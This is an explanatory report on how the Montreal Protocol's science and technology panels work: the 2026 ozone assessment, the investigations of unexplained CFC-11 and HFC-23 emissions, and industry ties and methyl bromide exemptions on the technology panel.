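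Somewhat oddly, the assessment team met to finalise the report and draft the messages of the Executive Summary in the week of 23 March 2026, about a month before the second external review began. Reviewers could still change those messages, because the draft summary was not due until June, but the team had already decided what it thought was most important.

The assessment could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June 2026. Authors could draft from unpublished results, as long as those results passed peer review in time. The rule keeps unrefereed claims out of the final text, but it also means the newest evidence is seven months old when the report comes out. The assessment could cite a study of industrial emissions by Reimann and colleagues, which came out in April, but no papers on the Antarctic ozone hole of September and October 2026.

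### Who settles the wording

WMO hosted the July meeting in Geneva to finalise the assessment. The timetable lists it as a panel review meeting for the Executive Summary, and NOAA calls the same five days the "Final Author Meeting". The scientists who wrote the chapters and the panel that commissioned them therefore settle the wording, after outside reviewers have commented on the chapters.

Governments do not approve the text line by line. This is inferred from the procedure, because neither the Parties' decision nor the timetable explicitly rules out such approval. None of the timetable's 22 entries is a session with government delegates, and the Executive Summary goes from the Geneva meeting to the treaty's secretariat. Under the decision, the panels submit their finished reports "for consideration" by the working group and the Meeting of the Parties in the following year. Delegates can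 then question the authors or refuse to act on the findings, but the text is already final.

Governments also influence the assessment by choosing the topics and endorsing the co-chairs. Two of the four current co-chairs work for US government agencies, and many of the scientists who write and review the chapters work in public laboratories. These ties give some governments, mainly rich ones with large research programmes, more contact with the drafting than others. The 2023 decision encourages the panels to involve scientists from developing countries closely and to seek regional and gender balance, but only to the best of their ability.

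The lack of an approval session also has a disadvantage. A government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary can't easily dispute it later, but the Parties to the Montreal Protocol haven't agreed to the SAP's text in this way. The panel depends on its scientific reputation and on those governments' delegates having used its reports for decades.

### What is small and what is not

ScienceAlert reports that more than 200 scientists were behind the 2022 assessment, and NOAA says that hundreds helped prepare and review the 2026 one. Most of them can't be chapter authors. The 2026 chapter on ozone-depleting substances has ten authors, including three lead authors, and the 2022 report had seven chapters. Seven chapters with ten authors each would have about 70 authors in total, and the remaining scientists would be reviewers and occasional contributors.

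The reports are also long. The 2022 assessment ran to 509 pages. The 2026 Executive Summary is 55 pages, though the 1989 instructions asked for ten. The summary has a preface, an introduction, highlights and a summary of each chapter, so a minister's adviser who wants only the main findings can stop early. A six-author update of the *Twenty Questions* guide is due in early 2027.

Four co-chairs run the assessment: Lucy Carpenter of the University of York, David Fahey of NOAA, Kenneth Jucks of NASA and Bonfils Safari of the University of Rwanda. The 2026 report carries the logos of five sponsors: WMO, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), NOAA, NASA and the European Commission. NOAA's laboratories supply editorial and support staff as well as authors and reviewers, so the panel does not need a large office of its own.

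This arrangement makes the assessment look cheaper than it is, because most of its cost is scientists' salaries, which their employers pay. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that the Parties approved a 2026 budget of $5.9 million for the Protocol's trust fund. That money has to support the treaty's whole secretariat and its meetings. If 200 scientists each gave a tenth of their working time for two years, they would contribute 40 person-years. At $150,000 per person-year, that would cost $6 million, about as much as the trust fund's budget for a year. The true figure could be well below or above this, since a reviewer may spend a few days on a chapter and a lead author several months.

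Approval took up little of the schedule. Authors spent about 15 months getting from rough drafts to the Geneva meeting, which lasted five days. Most of those months went on drafting, review and revision, and any body that wanted equally careful chapters would also need time for that work.

Money is getting tighter for the treaty as a whole. According to the Ozone Secretariat's record of the 2026 working group meeting, delegates heard a warning that the secretariat's cash would fall below its required reserves by 2031. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the Parties agreed to try shortening the 2027 working group meeting from five days to four, and to use software to help translate documents. They also asked the SAP for more work on HFC-23. Such requests cost the trust fund little as long as scientists' employers are willing to pay for their time.

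### Dependence on NASA and NOAA

The two American agencies supply two of the co-chairs and much of the evidence. Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026) lists the satellites behind the 2026 analysis of the ozone hole: NASA's Aura, NOAA-20, NOAA-21 and Suomi NPP, which the agencies operate jointly. NOAA also launches ozone-measuring balloons from the South Pole. According to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*, WMO coordinates wider long-term monitoring through its Global Atmosphere Watch programme and supplies data and expertise to the SAP. But a cut in American spending could affect the measurements, the authors' time and the editorial staff all at once.

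In its 2026 budget request, the Trump administration proposed abolishing NOAA's research office, which includes the laboratory where Fahey works, and cutting NASA's spending on Earth science by about half. The research office still existed in November 2026. The assessment seems to have kept to its schedule, since the Geneva meeting took place on the planned dates and the Executive Summary was out by early November.

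This is weak reassurance, because the 2026 report draws on observations made before any cuts could take full effect. Damage to the monitoring network would first appear as gaps in the data for the next assessment. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. In Kigali, the Parties discussed new stations in regions that have few, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how host countries would operate them.

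### What the 2022 assessment found, and what has changed since

The 2022 assessment concluded that the treaty was working. The Irish Times' *Ozone layer to recover by 2060 amid global phaseout of chemicals* (2023) reports its finding that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances and that ozone was recovering in the upper stratosphere. The projected dates for ozone to return to 1980 levels assumed that current policies would continue. The table lists them beside more recent estimates.

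| Region | Date in the 2022 assessment | More recent estimate | Source of the recent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic | about 2066 | around the late 2060s | NASA and NOAA, November 2025 |
| Antarctic | about 2066 | by the 2070s | ABC Audio, November 2026 |
| Arctic | about 2045 | – | – |
| Rest of the world | about 2040 | about 2073 at middle latitudes, probably by a different measure | Reimann and colleagues, April 2026 |

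None of the recent estimates comes from the 2026 Executive Summary, so they do not show whether the panel has changed its own dates. *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (IT-Online, 2025) gives a NASA and NOAA estimate that is consistent with the 2022 date. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026), which carries ABC Audio's report, attributes the later date only to "researchers", and that is not enough evidence to show that recovery is being delayed.

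The figure of 2073 has better support but is easy to misread. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that industrial emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11. That delay moves recovery from 2066 to 2073, whereas the assessment gives 2040 for the world outside the polar regions. The dates probably differ because Reimann and colleagues measured when chlorine and bromine return to their 1980 level, while the assessment's dates are for ozone itself. Ozone outside the polar regions can recover first because rising carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. If so, the delay is the figure to use from the study, and 2073 does not replace 2040.

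The delay comes from the treaty's exemption for feedstocks. Reimann and colleagues found that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, although negotiators had expected it to decline, and that about 3.6% now escapes instead of the assumed 0.5%. Emissions are therefore roughly 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and leakage were 0.5%. In 2023 the Parties asked the technology panel to assess these emissions, but a group of delegates discussing feedstocks at the 2025 meeting could not agree.

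Measurements of the Antarctic hole vary too much from year to year to settle a recovery date. Its average area at the height of the season was 18.7 million square kilometres in 2025, the fifth smallest since 1992. In 2026 it was 25 million, a third larger and the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA (2026). The main reason was weather. An unusually strong and large polar vortex, the ring of wind that encloses cold air over Antarctica, extended the area where ozone-destroying reactions could happen.

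Chlorine explains little of the change between the two years, because its concentration changes slowly. WMO quotes a NOAA scientist's estimate that levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their levels before the hole appeared. The 2026 hole was also shallower than the worst earlier ones. The lowest reading over the South Pole was 105 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, compared with a record low of 92 in October 2006. Because it takes decades to distinguish the underlying trend from this variation, governments lose little by waiting four years for a full assessment, though they could not assume the same wait would be as harmless in a field that changes as fast as AI.

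## Unexplained emissions of CFC-11 and HFC-23: answering the treaty's urgent questions

The Parties to the Montreal Protocol can get answers from their panels between quadrennial assessments. At any annual meeting, they can adopt a decision that puts a specific question to a panel and sets a date for the reply. The replies are short reports, roughly comparable to the thematic briefs that the UN AI Panel issues between its annual reports.

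The Parties have used this procedure for two gases whose emissions did not match what governments reported. Emissions of CFC-11, a gas the treaty bans, rose after 2012 and fell back in 2019, the year after scientists published evidence of the rise. Emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, are about 14 times the amount officially reported for chemical plants. The panels told the Parties about this gap in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and nobody has explained it.

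### A slower decline in CFC-11

The treaty has banned new production of CFC-11 everywhere since 2010. The gas still escapes from old insulating foam and cooling equipment, a stock that specialists call the bank. Because no country could legally add to the bank, scientists expected emissions to shrink and the concentration in the air to keep falling.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the concentration of CFC-11 at remote stations fell at a constant rate from 2002 to 2012 and then at about half that rate. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50% at the same time. Air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so a larger difference points to new emissions in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 also began to rise and fall with other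 industrial gases, which suggests that polluted air was carrying it there.

The team estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. According to a fact sheet on the paper, NOAA's *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), the new emissions slowed the decline of chlorine in the atmosphere, which partly offset the treaty's gains.

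### Calculating emissions from the air

The estimate rests on simple accounting, which scientists call a mass balance. The total amount of a gas in the atmosphere, its burden, grows with emissions and shrinks as natural processes break the gas down:

change in burden per year = emissions − (burden ÷ lifetime)

The burden and its yearly change come from measurements, and the lifetime comes from chemistry and atmospheric models. That leaves emissions as the only unknown:

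emissions = change in burden per year + (burden ÷ lifetime)

Each part per trillion of CFC-11 in the atmosphere weighs about 24,300 tonnes, because the atmosphere contains about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of air and a mole of CFC-11 weighs 137.4 grams. CFC-11 has a lifetime of 52 years, so a little under 2% of the amount in the atmosphere disappears each year, close to the 2% that Associated Press (2018) gives. The table applies the formula to rounded measurements.

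| | 2002 to 2012 | Around 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration (parts per trillion) | 247 | 230 |
| Burden (million tonnes) | 6.00 | 5.59 |
| Natural removal (tonnes a year) | 115,400 | 107,500 |
| Change in concentration (parts per trillion a year) | −2 | −1 |
| Change in burden (tonnes a year) | −48,600 | −24,300 |
| Emissions (tonnes a year) | 66,800 | 83,200 |

Emissions rise by about 16,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, which is within the published range. The published central figure of 13,000 tonnes comes from a fuller model and unrounded data.

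The lifetime is the least certain input, but it has little effect on the size of the increase. Assuming a shorter lifetime raises both emission figures, but the difference between them stays between 15,000 and 17,000 tonnes for lifetimes from 45 to 60 years. A lifetime that changed during the period would be a more serious problem. If air movements had carried less CFC-11 up to the altitudes where it breaks down, lengthening its effective lifetime to about 61 years by 2016, then even with no new emissions the decline would have slowed as much as it did. Montzka and colleagues tested this possibility with three-dimensional simulations and concluded that changes in the stratosphere might account for up to half of the apparent increase.

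None of the inputs comes from a government's report on its own industry. CFC-11 lasts long enough to spread around the world, so a few stations on remote coasts and mountains can measure the global total, including factory emissions that nobody declared. National reports mattered only for comparison, and the measurements contradicted them.

Montzka and colleagues judged that the increase looked unrelated to past production and that new, unreported production was the likely cause. The calculation did not prove illegal production, because old foam could in principle have started to leak faster. But emissions from this shrinking stock would have had to rise by about a quarter.

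### Tracing the increase to eastern China

Scientists can't tell from a global total where a gas came from. They need stations close enough to the source to catch a plume before it disperses. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues published *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, which used measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that both stations recorded spikes in CFC-11 as pollution passed overhead, and that the spikes grew after 2012. The researchers explain in Dialogue Earth that they used weather data to simulate how plumes travel and traced the spikes back to the places that could have produced them.

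Researchers found that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher (plus or minus 3,000) in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. This increase accounted for 40 to 60% of the global rise and, according to Nature Asia, came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Stations outside Asia picked up signals consistent with falling emissions, but many regions have no station close enough to detect a change, so the source of the rest of the rise is unknown.

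The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* acknowledges that the measurements could not identify the industry responsible either. But the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) and the New York Times had both reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11, and Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal plants.

### Decision XXX/3 and the panels' replies

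Governments took up the problem quickly. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2018) reports that much of the working group meeting in July 2018 dealt with it. In November, in Quito, the Parties adopted Decision XXX/3, which asked the SAP for a report on the monitoring and modelling evidence, and the technology panel (TEAP) for information on the production, uses and banks that could be responsible. Both panels had to produce preliminary findings for the following summer.

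| Date | Step | Months after the first paper |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Montzka and colleagues report rising emissions | 0 |
| July 2018 | The Parties' working group discusses the finding | 2 |
| November 2018 | The Parties adopt Decision XXX/3 | 6 |
| May 2019 | Rigby, Park and colleagues trace much of the rise to eastern China | 12 |
| September 2019 | The TEAP delivers its final reply | 16 |
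| February 2021 | Scientists report that emissions fell in 2019 | 33 |
| Later in 2021 | The SAP publishes its final reply | Over 33 |

The TEAP concluded that leakage from old products was unlikely to explain the emissions and that the most likely cause was new production of CFC-11 for insulating foam. The panel estimated that, because foam traps most of the gas, factories would have had to make 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year to cause the extra emissions. The panel could not have reached these conclusions from atmospheric measurements alone, because they depend on how manufacturers make foam and how fast the foam leaks.

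Global CFC-11 emissions had fallen by the time the SAP finished. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019*, reported a drop of 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between those two years. The 2019 total of 52,000 tonnes was close to the average for 2008 to 2012. Eastern China's emissions had also returned to about their earlier level, at 5,000 tonnes.

The panels can take only part of the credit for this. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, fell a year or two before its CFC-11 emissions did. This suggests production was already dropping in 2017 and 2018, possibly before the first paper and probably before Decision XXX/3. Journalists' reports and Chinese enforcement may have mattered more than the formal replies. But the replies gave governments an explanation from their own advisers, which made it harder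 to dismiss the first paper's finding as a measurement error.

Most of the delay came before anyone asked the panels a question. The decline in CFC-11 slowed after 2012, but the first paper on it appeared in 2018, partly because it takes several years of data to distinguish such a change from normal variation. The Parties then quickly adopted a decision, and the TEAP replied in ten months. The Conversation (2019) argues that a larger regional monitoring network could identify future breaches sooner.

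Opinions differ on how much the extra emissions could have damaged the ozone layer. EFCTC, a European trade body for fluorocarbon producers, estimated that they added about 1% to stratospheric chlorine, and said they would not significantly affect the ozone layer's recovery even if they continued. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Maryland, told the Associated Press that continued production would threaten the recovery.

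The SAP's 2018 assessment is closer to Salawitch's view. The panel calculated that if total CFC-11 emissions, including those from new production and leakage from old products, stayed at 67,000 tonnes a year, ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine would return to their 1980 level about 7 years late at middle latitudes and 20 years late in the polar regions. The fall in emissions in 2019 avoided most of that delay, but Montzka and colleagues estimated that 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 were already in new foam.

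### The gap in HFC-23

HFC-23 forms when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a feedstock for plastics such as those in non-stick coatings. Without controls, a plant generates 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. *Countries Discuss the HFC-23 Blind Spot and More* (2024), from the American environmental group NRDC, gives HFC-23 14,800 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide and an atmospheric lifetime of 228 years. The Kigali Amendment requires Parties to destroy this by-product "to the extent practicable".

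The mass balance works especially well for HFC-23 because so little of it breaks down. *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025), the SAP's second reply on the subject, gives a concentration of 36.8 parts per trillion in 2023, up 0.97 in a year. One part per trillion weighs about 12,400 tonnes, so the amount in the atmosphere grew by about 12,000 tonnes. About 2,000 tonnes broke down naturally (456,000 tonnes in the atmosphere divided by a lifetime of 228 years). Emissions were therefore about 14,000 tonnes, and the panel's own figure is 14,200, with an uncertainty of 700.

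The next table compares this kind of measurement with what governments report, using 2024 figures from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026).

| HFC-23 in 2024 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Generated by plants making HCFCs and HFCs, before any capture or destruction | 23,809 |
| Emitted by those plants, according to governments | 1,003 |
| Emitted by other known industrial sources and uses, as a recent annual estimate | 500 to 2,500 |
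| Emitted in total, from atmospheric measurements | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

According to official figures, plants captured or destroyed about 96% of the HFC-23 they generated. If the whole gap came from these plants, they would have released about half of what they generated.

Between 1995 and 2014, measured emissions differed from those expected from countries' reports by only 700 tonnes a year on average. The gap began to grow in 2015 and reached about 15,000 tonnes within four or five years. During that time, a few developing countries reported that they were destroying much more of the gas, so emissions should have fallen, but measured emissions rose.

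Before then, companies could earn carbon credits for destroying HFC-23 under a UN scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, which also verified the destruction. Most of it took place in China. In 2025 the TEAP told the Parties that the market for these credits had ended in 2015, but that any link with the gap would be speculative. The timing is a reason to investigate whether destruction continued at the rate countries reported, though it does not show that any plant stopped.

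### Three years of replies

In October 2023 the Parties adopted Decision XXXV/7, which asked the SAP for a report on HFC-23. The panel's September 2024 report put the gap at 10,500 to 12,500 tonnes in 2022 and found that HFC-23 formed in the air from other fluorinated gases could account for at most 430 tonnes a year. Montzka and colleagues reported in their 2025 reply that two later laboratory studies had halved that limit to 215 tonnes, so these reactions could explain even less of the gap.

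The Parties discussed the 2024 findings at their Bangkok meeting, which began on 28 October. IISD describes the HFC-23 talks as among the most heated of the meeting. According to NRDC, the resulting decision encouraged "relevant" countries to investigate possible underreporting and invited them to monitor the gas. The decision also led to the 2025 reply, in which the SAP left its main conclusions unchanged.

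The matter came up again at the 37th meeting, in Nairobi in November 2025. UNEP's record of the meeting describes the updated reports as an opportunity to demonstrate "the Protocol's agility in responding to emerging threats". In the negotiations that followed, Canada, the European Union, Norway and Switzerland proposed asking for a further update, and some delegates questioned the purpose of repeating the same request.

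One delegation then wanted the panels to give more detail on the discrepancy in eastern China. Delegates disagreed strongly about whether a decision should mention a specific region, and they eventually removed the wording, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). The final decision asked for more analysis of the discrepancy and invited countries with HCFC-22 plants to voluntarily describe how they estimate their emissions.

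This deletion narrowed the request but did not censor the science, since the SAP report under discussion in Nairobi already named eastern China and gave a figure for it. This is a benefit of having governments negotiate the question and scientists write the answer.

Four Parties (China, the European Union, Peru and Russia) supplied further information in response to the Nairobi decision. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel used it in its September 2026 reply but still could not account for a difference of about 10,000 tonnes. It found no new source or change in production since 2015 large enough to explain the difference. It also questioned whether countries' reported data cover every source, and was not confident that all countries use the same method.

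The national figures give some grounds for this doubt. China reported 938 tonnes from 23 facilities in 2024, an average of 41 tonnes each, while the United States reported 57 tonnes from ten facilities and the European Union 1.5 tonnes from four. India reported zero. The TEAP could not fully explain such large differences between plants.

The Parties adopted another decision at Kigali in November 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat, it encourages countries to share emissions estimates based on atmospheric observations, again voluntarily, and asks the SAP for more analysis.

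### Why a clear finding did not settle the matter

Atmospheric measurements have firmly established the global total of HFC-23 emissions, but they don't show the cause. Plants may be destroying less HFC-23 than they report, or there may be a large source that nobody has identified. The regional evidence is incomplete, since all the regional estimates for 2023 add up to 6,100 tonnes, or 43% of global emissions.

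Most of that comes from eastern China. Measurements at Gosan indicate emissions of 5,600 ± 700 tonnes there, while China reported about 900 tonnes for the whole country. The difference accounts for roughly 40% of the global gap and may understate China's share, because Gosan does not detect emissions from all of the country.

Measured emissions also exceed reported ones outside China. Measurements indicate that South Korea emitted 230 tonnes and western Japan 100, but each country reported less than 10 tonnes to the Ozone Secretariat. Seven countries in north-western Europe emitted about 150 tonnes but reported 20 under the UN climate convention. These amounts are small compared with the global gap, but they suggest that official reports can be too low even in countries with good monitoring and strong regulators.

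Incomplete evidence can't be the whole explanation, because scientists had also located only about half of the increase in CFC-11. The law was different in the two cases. The limit on CFC-11 production was essentially zero, so large-scale new production was a breach whoever was responsible. The duty to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable" sets no number, so a government can argue about what was practicable. EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* says the gap raises concerns about compliance, but the Parties have treated it as a scientific puzzle.

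The treaty's compliance system also relies heavily on countries' own data. At the Nairobi meeting, the Parties found Armenia, Comoros, Iceland, and São Tomé and Príncipe in non-compliance because they had not submitted their 2024 data on time. The Parties made no such finding about HFC-23. Unexplained emissions are harder to attribute to a country than a missing report.

Political embarrassment may also matter. The CFC-11 came from secret factories, which a government could close while presenting itself as enforcing the treaty. HFC-23 comes mainly from plants that the authorities know about and whose emissions they report, so accepting that these plants caused the gap would mean admitting that official figures were wrong. This is an inference from comparing the two cases, since the meeting records do not give delegations' motives. It would help to explain why mentioning one region caused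 such a dispute, given that the Parties normally decide by consensus.

The replies may still have done some good. Global HFC-23 emissions fell from 16,900 tonnes a year in 2018 and 2019 to 14,200 in 2023. Lower emissions from eastern China can account for about 80% of the fall between 2019 and 2023. NRDC notes that emissions began to decline after the problem came to light in 2020, but the Kigali rules on HFC-23 took effect at the same time, so the two influences are hard to separate. The first formal reply from the SAP came only in 2024, and global emissions have been roughly flat since 2022.

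### Gaps in the regional monitoring of gases

Better regional monitoring would make the HFC-23 dispute easier to resolve. No estimates based on atmospheric measurements exist after 2019 for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States, which produce most of the remaining HFC-23. Together they reported emitting only about 50 tonnes a year from the relevant plants. Nobody outside those countries can currently check whether that figure is right.

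According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026), an advisory committee under the Vienna Convention has identified ten regions and locations where new stations would fill gaps and is evaluating five of them first. The committee and the secretariat have developed an online tool that lets a government estimate what a station would cost to build and run.

The money available so far pays for planning. The Parties set aside $400,000 for the first site evaluations in 2024 and up to $100,000 for further work in 2026. They also asked the committee that runs the treaty's fund for developing countries to consider supporting pilot projects. The Kigali talks on new stations, which ended without a decision, also covered who would govern and pay for the stations, how countries would share the data and who would be liable.

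These questions are harder than the technical ones. A station's data may implicate the country that hosts it or a neighbour, so governments have reason to want control over publication. The existing network partly avoids this problem because pollution crosses borders. Stations in South Korea and Japan, for example, detected CFC-11 from China. Emissions from plants deep inside large countries are harder to detect from abroad.

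### The shrinking network of ozone stations

A different network measures the ozone layer itself. Its ground stations calculate the total ozone overhead by comparing the intensity of sunlight at different wavelengths. Measuring CFC-11 and other industrial gases requires separate instruments, although some observatories, such as NOAA's at Mauna Loa, have both kinds. The number of stations measuring total ozone has fallen from about 130 to about 110.

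WMO (2026) lists atmospheric monitoring as essential to inform policy. Satellites cover a much wider area than ground stations, but their instruments can deteriorate in orbit, as the Ozone Trends Panel found in the 1980s. With fewer stations, a similar fault would be harder to detect, particularly in regions that have only one or two.

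## Industry experts on the technology panel: exemptions and funding

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) could estimate how much CFC-11 the secret factories were making because its committees include people who know how manufacturers blow foam. Governments also ask these experts which users still need a banned chemical and how much money developing countries will need to comply. On both questions, the experts' employers or home countries may gain from a particular answer.

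### Who sits on the panel and its committees

TEAP (2026) lists 21 members. Ten come from developing countries, close to the rules' target of half. The United States has four members, and Brazil and the United Kingdom have three each.

The five technical options committees do most of the detailed work. More than 150 volunteers serve on the panel and these committees, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The committees on refrigeration and on medical and chemical uses have 40 members each, twice the size the rules describe, and each already works as two subcommittees.

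The panel publishes a list of the expertise it lacks, and governments nominate people by sending in their CVs (Ozone Secretariat, *TEAP expertise required*, 2026). Under the panel's terms of reference, a committee's co-chairs then appoint its members in consultation with the panel, so the co-chairs' backgrounds matter a good deal.

Two of the three co-chairs of the medical and chemicals committee come from the fluorochemical industry, according to the signed declarations in the Ozone Secretariat's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members*. Takeshi Eriguchi is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese company that makes HCFCs, HFCs and some of their replacements. Jianjun Zhang works for a Chinese trade association whose members produce ozone-depleting substances and HFCs. The third co-chair, Helen Tope, is an independent consultant whose potential clients include organisations with an interest in the treaty.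 The committee's members include a product leader at AstraZeneca, which makes inhalers, but also a paediatrician from Ghana and an adviser to Kuwait's environment authority.

The mix differs elsewhere on the panel. The Ozone Secretariat's *Refrigeration TOC Members* lists an engineering professor at the American University in Cairo as a co-chair, and its *TEAP Members* lists Bella Maranion, a co-chair of the whole panel, as a full-time employee of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Counting the company employees across all five committees would be more informative than these examples, but it would mean going through the declarations one at a time.

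Travel funding also affects who can serve. The treaty's secretariat normally covers travel only for experts from developing countries. Experts from richer countries usually need an employer willing to pay, and a company that makes refrigerants has a better reason to pay than a university does. AGC funds Eriguchi's participation. One member of his committee, a retired drug company executive, pays his own expenses.

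### What members must disclose

The Parties adopted the panel's current conflict-of-interest guidelines in 2012. Every member signs a declaration of interests each year, reports any material change within 30 days, and agrees in writing to follow the guidelines as a condition of serving. The declaration covers patents and other proprietary interests, shares, employment, advice to governments, research grants and the source of funding for the member's work on the panel. It also covers the interests of partners and dependants. The retired executive, for example, discloses that his wife owns shares in AstraZeneca. Members may withhold some information, but they must declare that they have.

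The guidelines allow a member with a conflict of interest to stay on and be recused from only the work that the conflict affects. This suits a committee that needs a refrigerant company employee's knowledge on most questions but does not want that person to judge the company's own product.

The declarations are public, so any delegate can check who employs the people giving advice, but they are less useful for judging how much an interest matters. Eriguchi's employer sells the chemicals under discussion, yet he reports no proprietary or financial interest in the subject because the form records employment under a separate heading. Zhang enters "None" under employment because he works for the trade association as a volunteer. Both describe their positions plainly elsewhere on the form, but a reader who looked only for declared financial interests would miss two of the most relevant connections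 on the committee.

Recusal also works best for narrow conflicts. It can keep an employee out of the review of their own company's application, but many of the panel's questions affect a whole industry. If every member whose employer had a stake in the future of HFCs stepped aside, the committees would lose much of their expertise.

### The test for a critical use

Methyl bromide put these arrangements under more strain than any other chemical. The gas kills insects, weeds, fungi and worms in soil, and farmers relied on it before planting high-value crops, such as the strawberries and almonds mentioned in Down To Earth's *Administrative and discussion on agenda items dominate the first day of MOP*. The Parties added it to the treaty in 1992 and later agreed that industrialised countries would stop using it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. They left out fumigation for quarantine and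 before shipment, which protects importing countries from pests, and allowed exemptions for "critical uses".

Decision IX/6, which the Parties adopted in 1997, defines a critical use. The government nominating the use has to determine two things:

- Doing without methyl bromide would cause a significant market disruption.
- Users have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits their crops and circumstances.

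The decision adds conditions for making or importing new methyl bromide. Users must have taken all feasible steps to reduce how much they need and how much escapes, existing stocks must be insufficient, and the country must be working to develop alternatives and get them approved.

The critical-use test is easier to meet than the essential-use test for CFCs and halons, which requires a use to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. Strawberry growing would probably not meet the essential-use test. Under the critical-use test, growers could qualify by showing that a ban would seriously disrupt their market, and the Parties did not specify how large the disruption had to be.

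Governments sent in nominations about two years before the year of use. The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee examined each one, questioned the government about it and published provisional recommendations. The Parties' working group discussed these midyear, the committee then issued final recommendations, and the Parties decided at their annual meeting. The committee could recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or report that it had too little information to judge. It often reduced a request by assuming that growers could use a lower dose under plastic film that traps the gas.

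In the United States, the EPA combined applications from growers' groups and other users into a national nomination. Most of the evidence that alternatives would not work therefore came from people who wanted to keep using methyl bromide. The committee could challenge that evidence, but its members were volunteers who could hardly run their own field trials in Florida or California.

### What the United States asked for and received

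The American requests were by far the largest. In 1991, before controls began, the country used about 25,500 tonnes of methyl bromide. The table gives rounded figures for the first four years after the deadline.

| Year | Requested (tonnes) | Authorised by the Parties (tonnes) | Authorised amount as a share of 1991 use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,800 | 9,600 | 37% |
| 2006 | 9,400 | 8,100 | 32% |
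| 2007 | 7,400 | 6,700 | 26% |
| 2008 | 6,400 | 5,400 | 21% |

In 2004 the treaty limited new American production and imports to 30% of the 1991 level. The exemption for 2005, when use was supposed to end, was larger than that limit. The Parties could not agree on it at their regular meeting in November 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following March. They compromised by keeping new supply at 30% and requiring the rest to come from stocks.

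The American case for an exemption is weakest on existing stocks of methyl bromide. Under Decision IX/6, new production was acceptable only if stocks were insufficient. The EPA had treated the total size of the stocks as confidential business information, but later disclosed that companies held about 13,000 tonnes at the start of 2005, more than the whole exemption for that year. Much of this may have belonged to suppliers whose customers did not qualify for an exemption, and using it all would have left no reserve for later years. Still, the Parties allowed about 7,700 tonnes of new supply without a published figure for the stocks.

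The environmental group NRDC challenged the EPA in court for allowing too much new production. In 2006 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because it did not regard the Parties' decisions as law that American courts could enforce. So even if the Parties had fully adopted a strict recommendation on an exemption, its effect would have depended on the US government's willingness to follow it.

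The Montreal Protocol assigns methyl bromide an ozone depletion potential of 0.6. If all 9,600 tonnes had reached the air, they would have done as much damage as about 5,700 tonnes of CFC-11, a little under half of the unexplained annual emissions that caused alarm in 2018. The actual damage was smaller because soil breaks down part of the gas. Methyl bromide also lasts less than a year in the atmosphere, so its contribution disappears soon after its use stops.

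American exemptions for methyl bromide kept falling after 2008, and the last one, for 2016, was about 235 tonnes, less than 1% of 1991 use. Other countries still applied for small amounts. Down To Earth reports that South Africa sought a critical-use exemption after having difficulty with alternatives, and that a delegate from Jordan, which had already stopped using methyl bromide, urged everyone else to do the same.

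### Did interests shape the advice?

The sociologist Brian Gareau makes the fullest case that they did. His *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) argues that the United States used the exemption to protect its growers, particularly California's strawberry industry, and that the treaty's priorities had shifted from preventing harm to avoiding economic loss. *Neoliberal Knowledge* (2008), an earlier article he wrote with Melanie DuPuis, argues that the kind of knowledge that counted had changed too. Negotiators in the 1980s dealt with damage to the shared atmosphere, while the critical-use process dealt with costs to particular groups of growers, who knew more about those costs than anyone who might question them.

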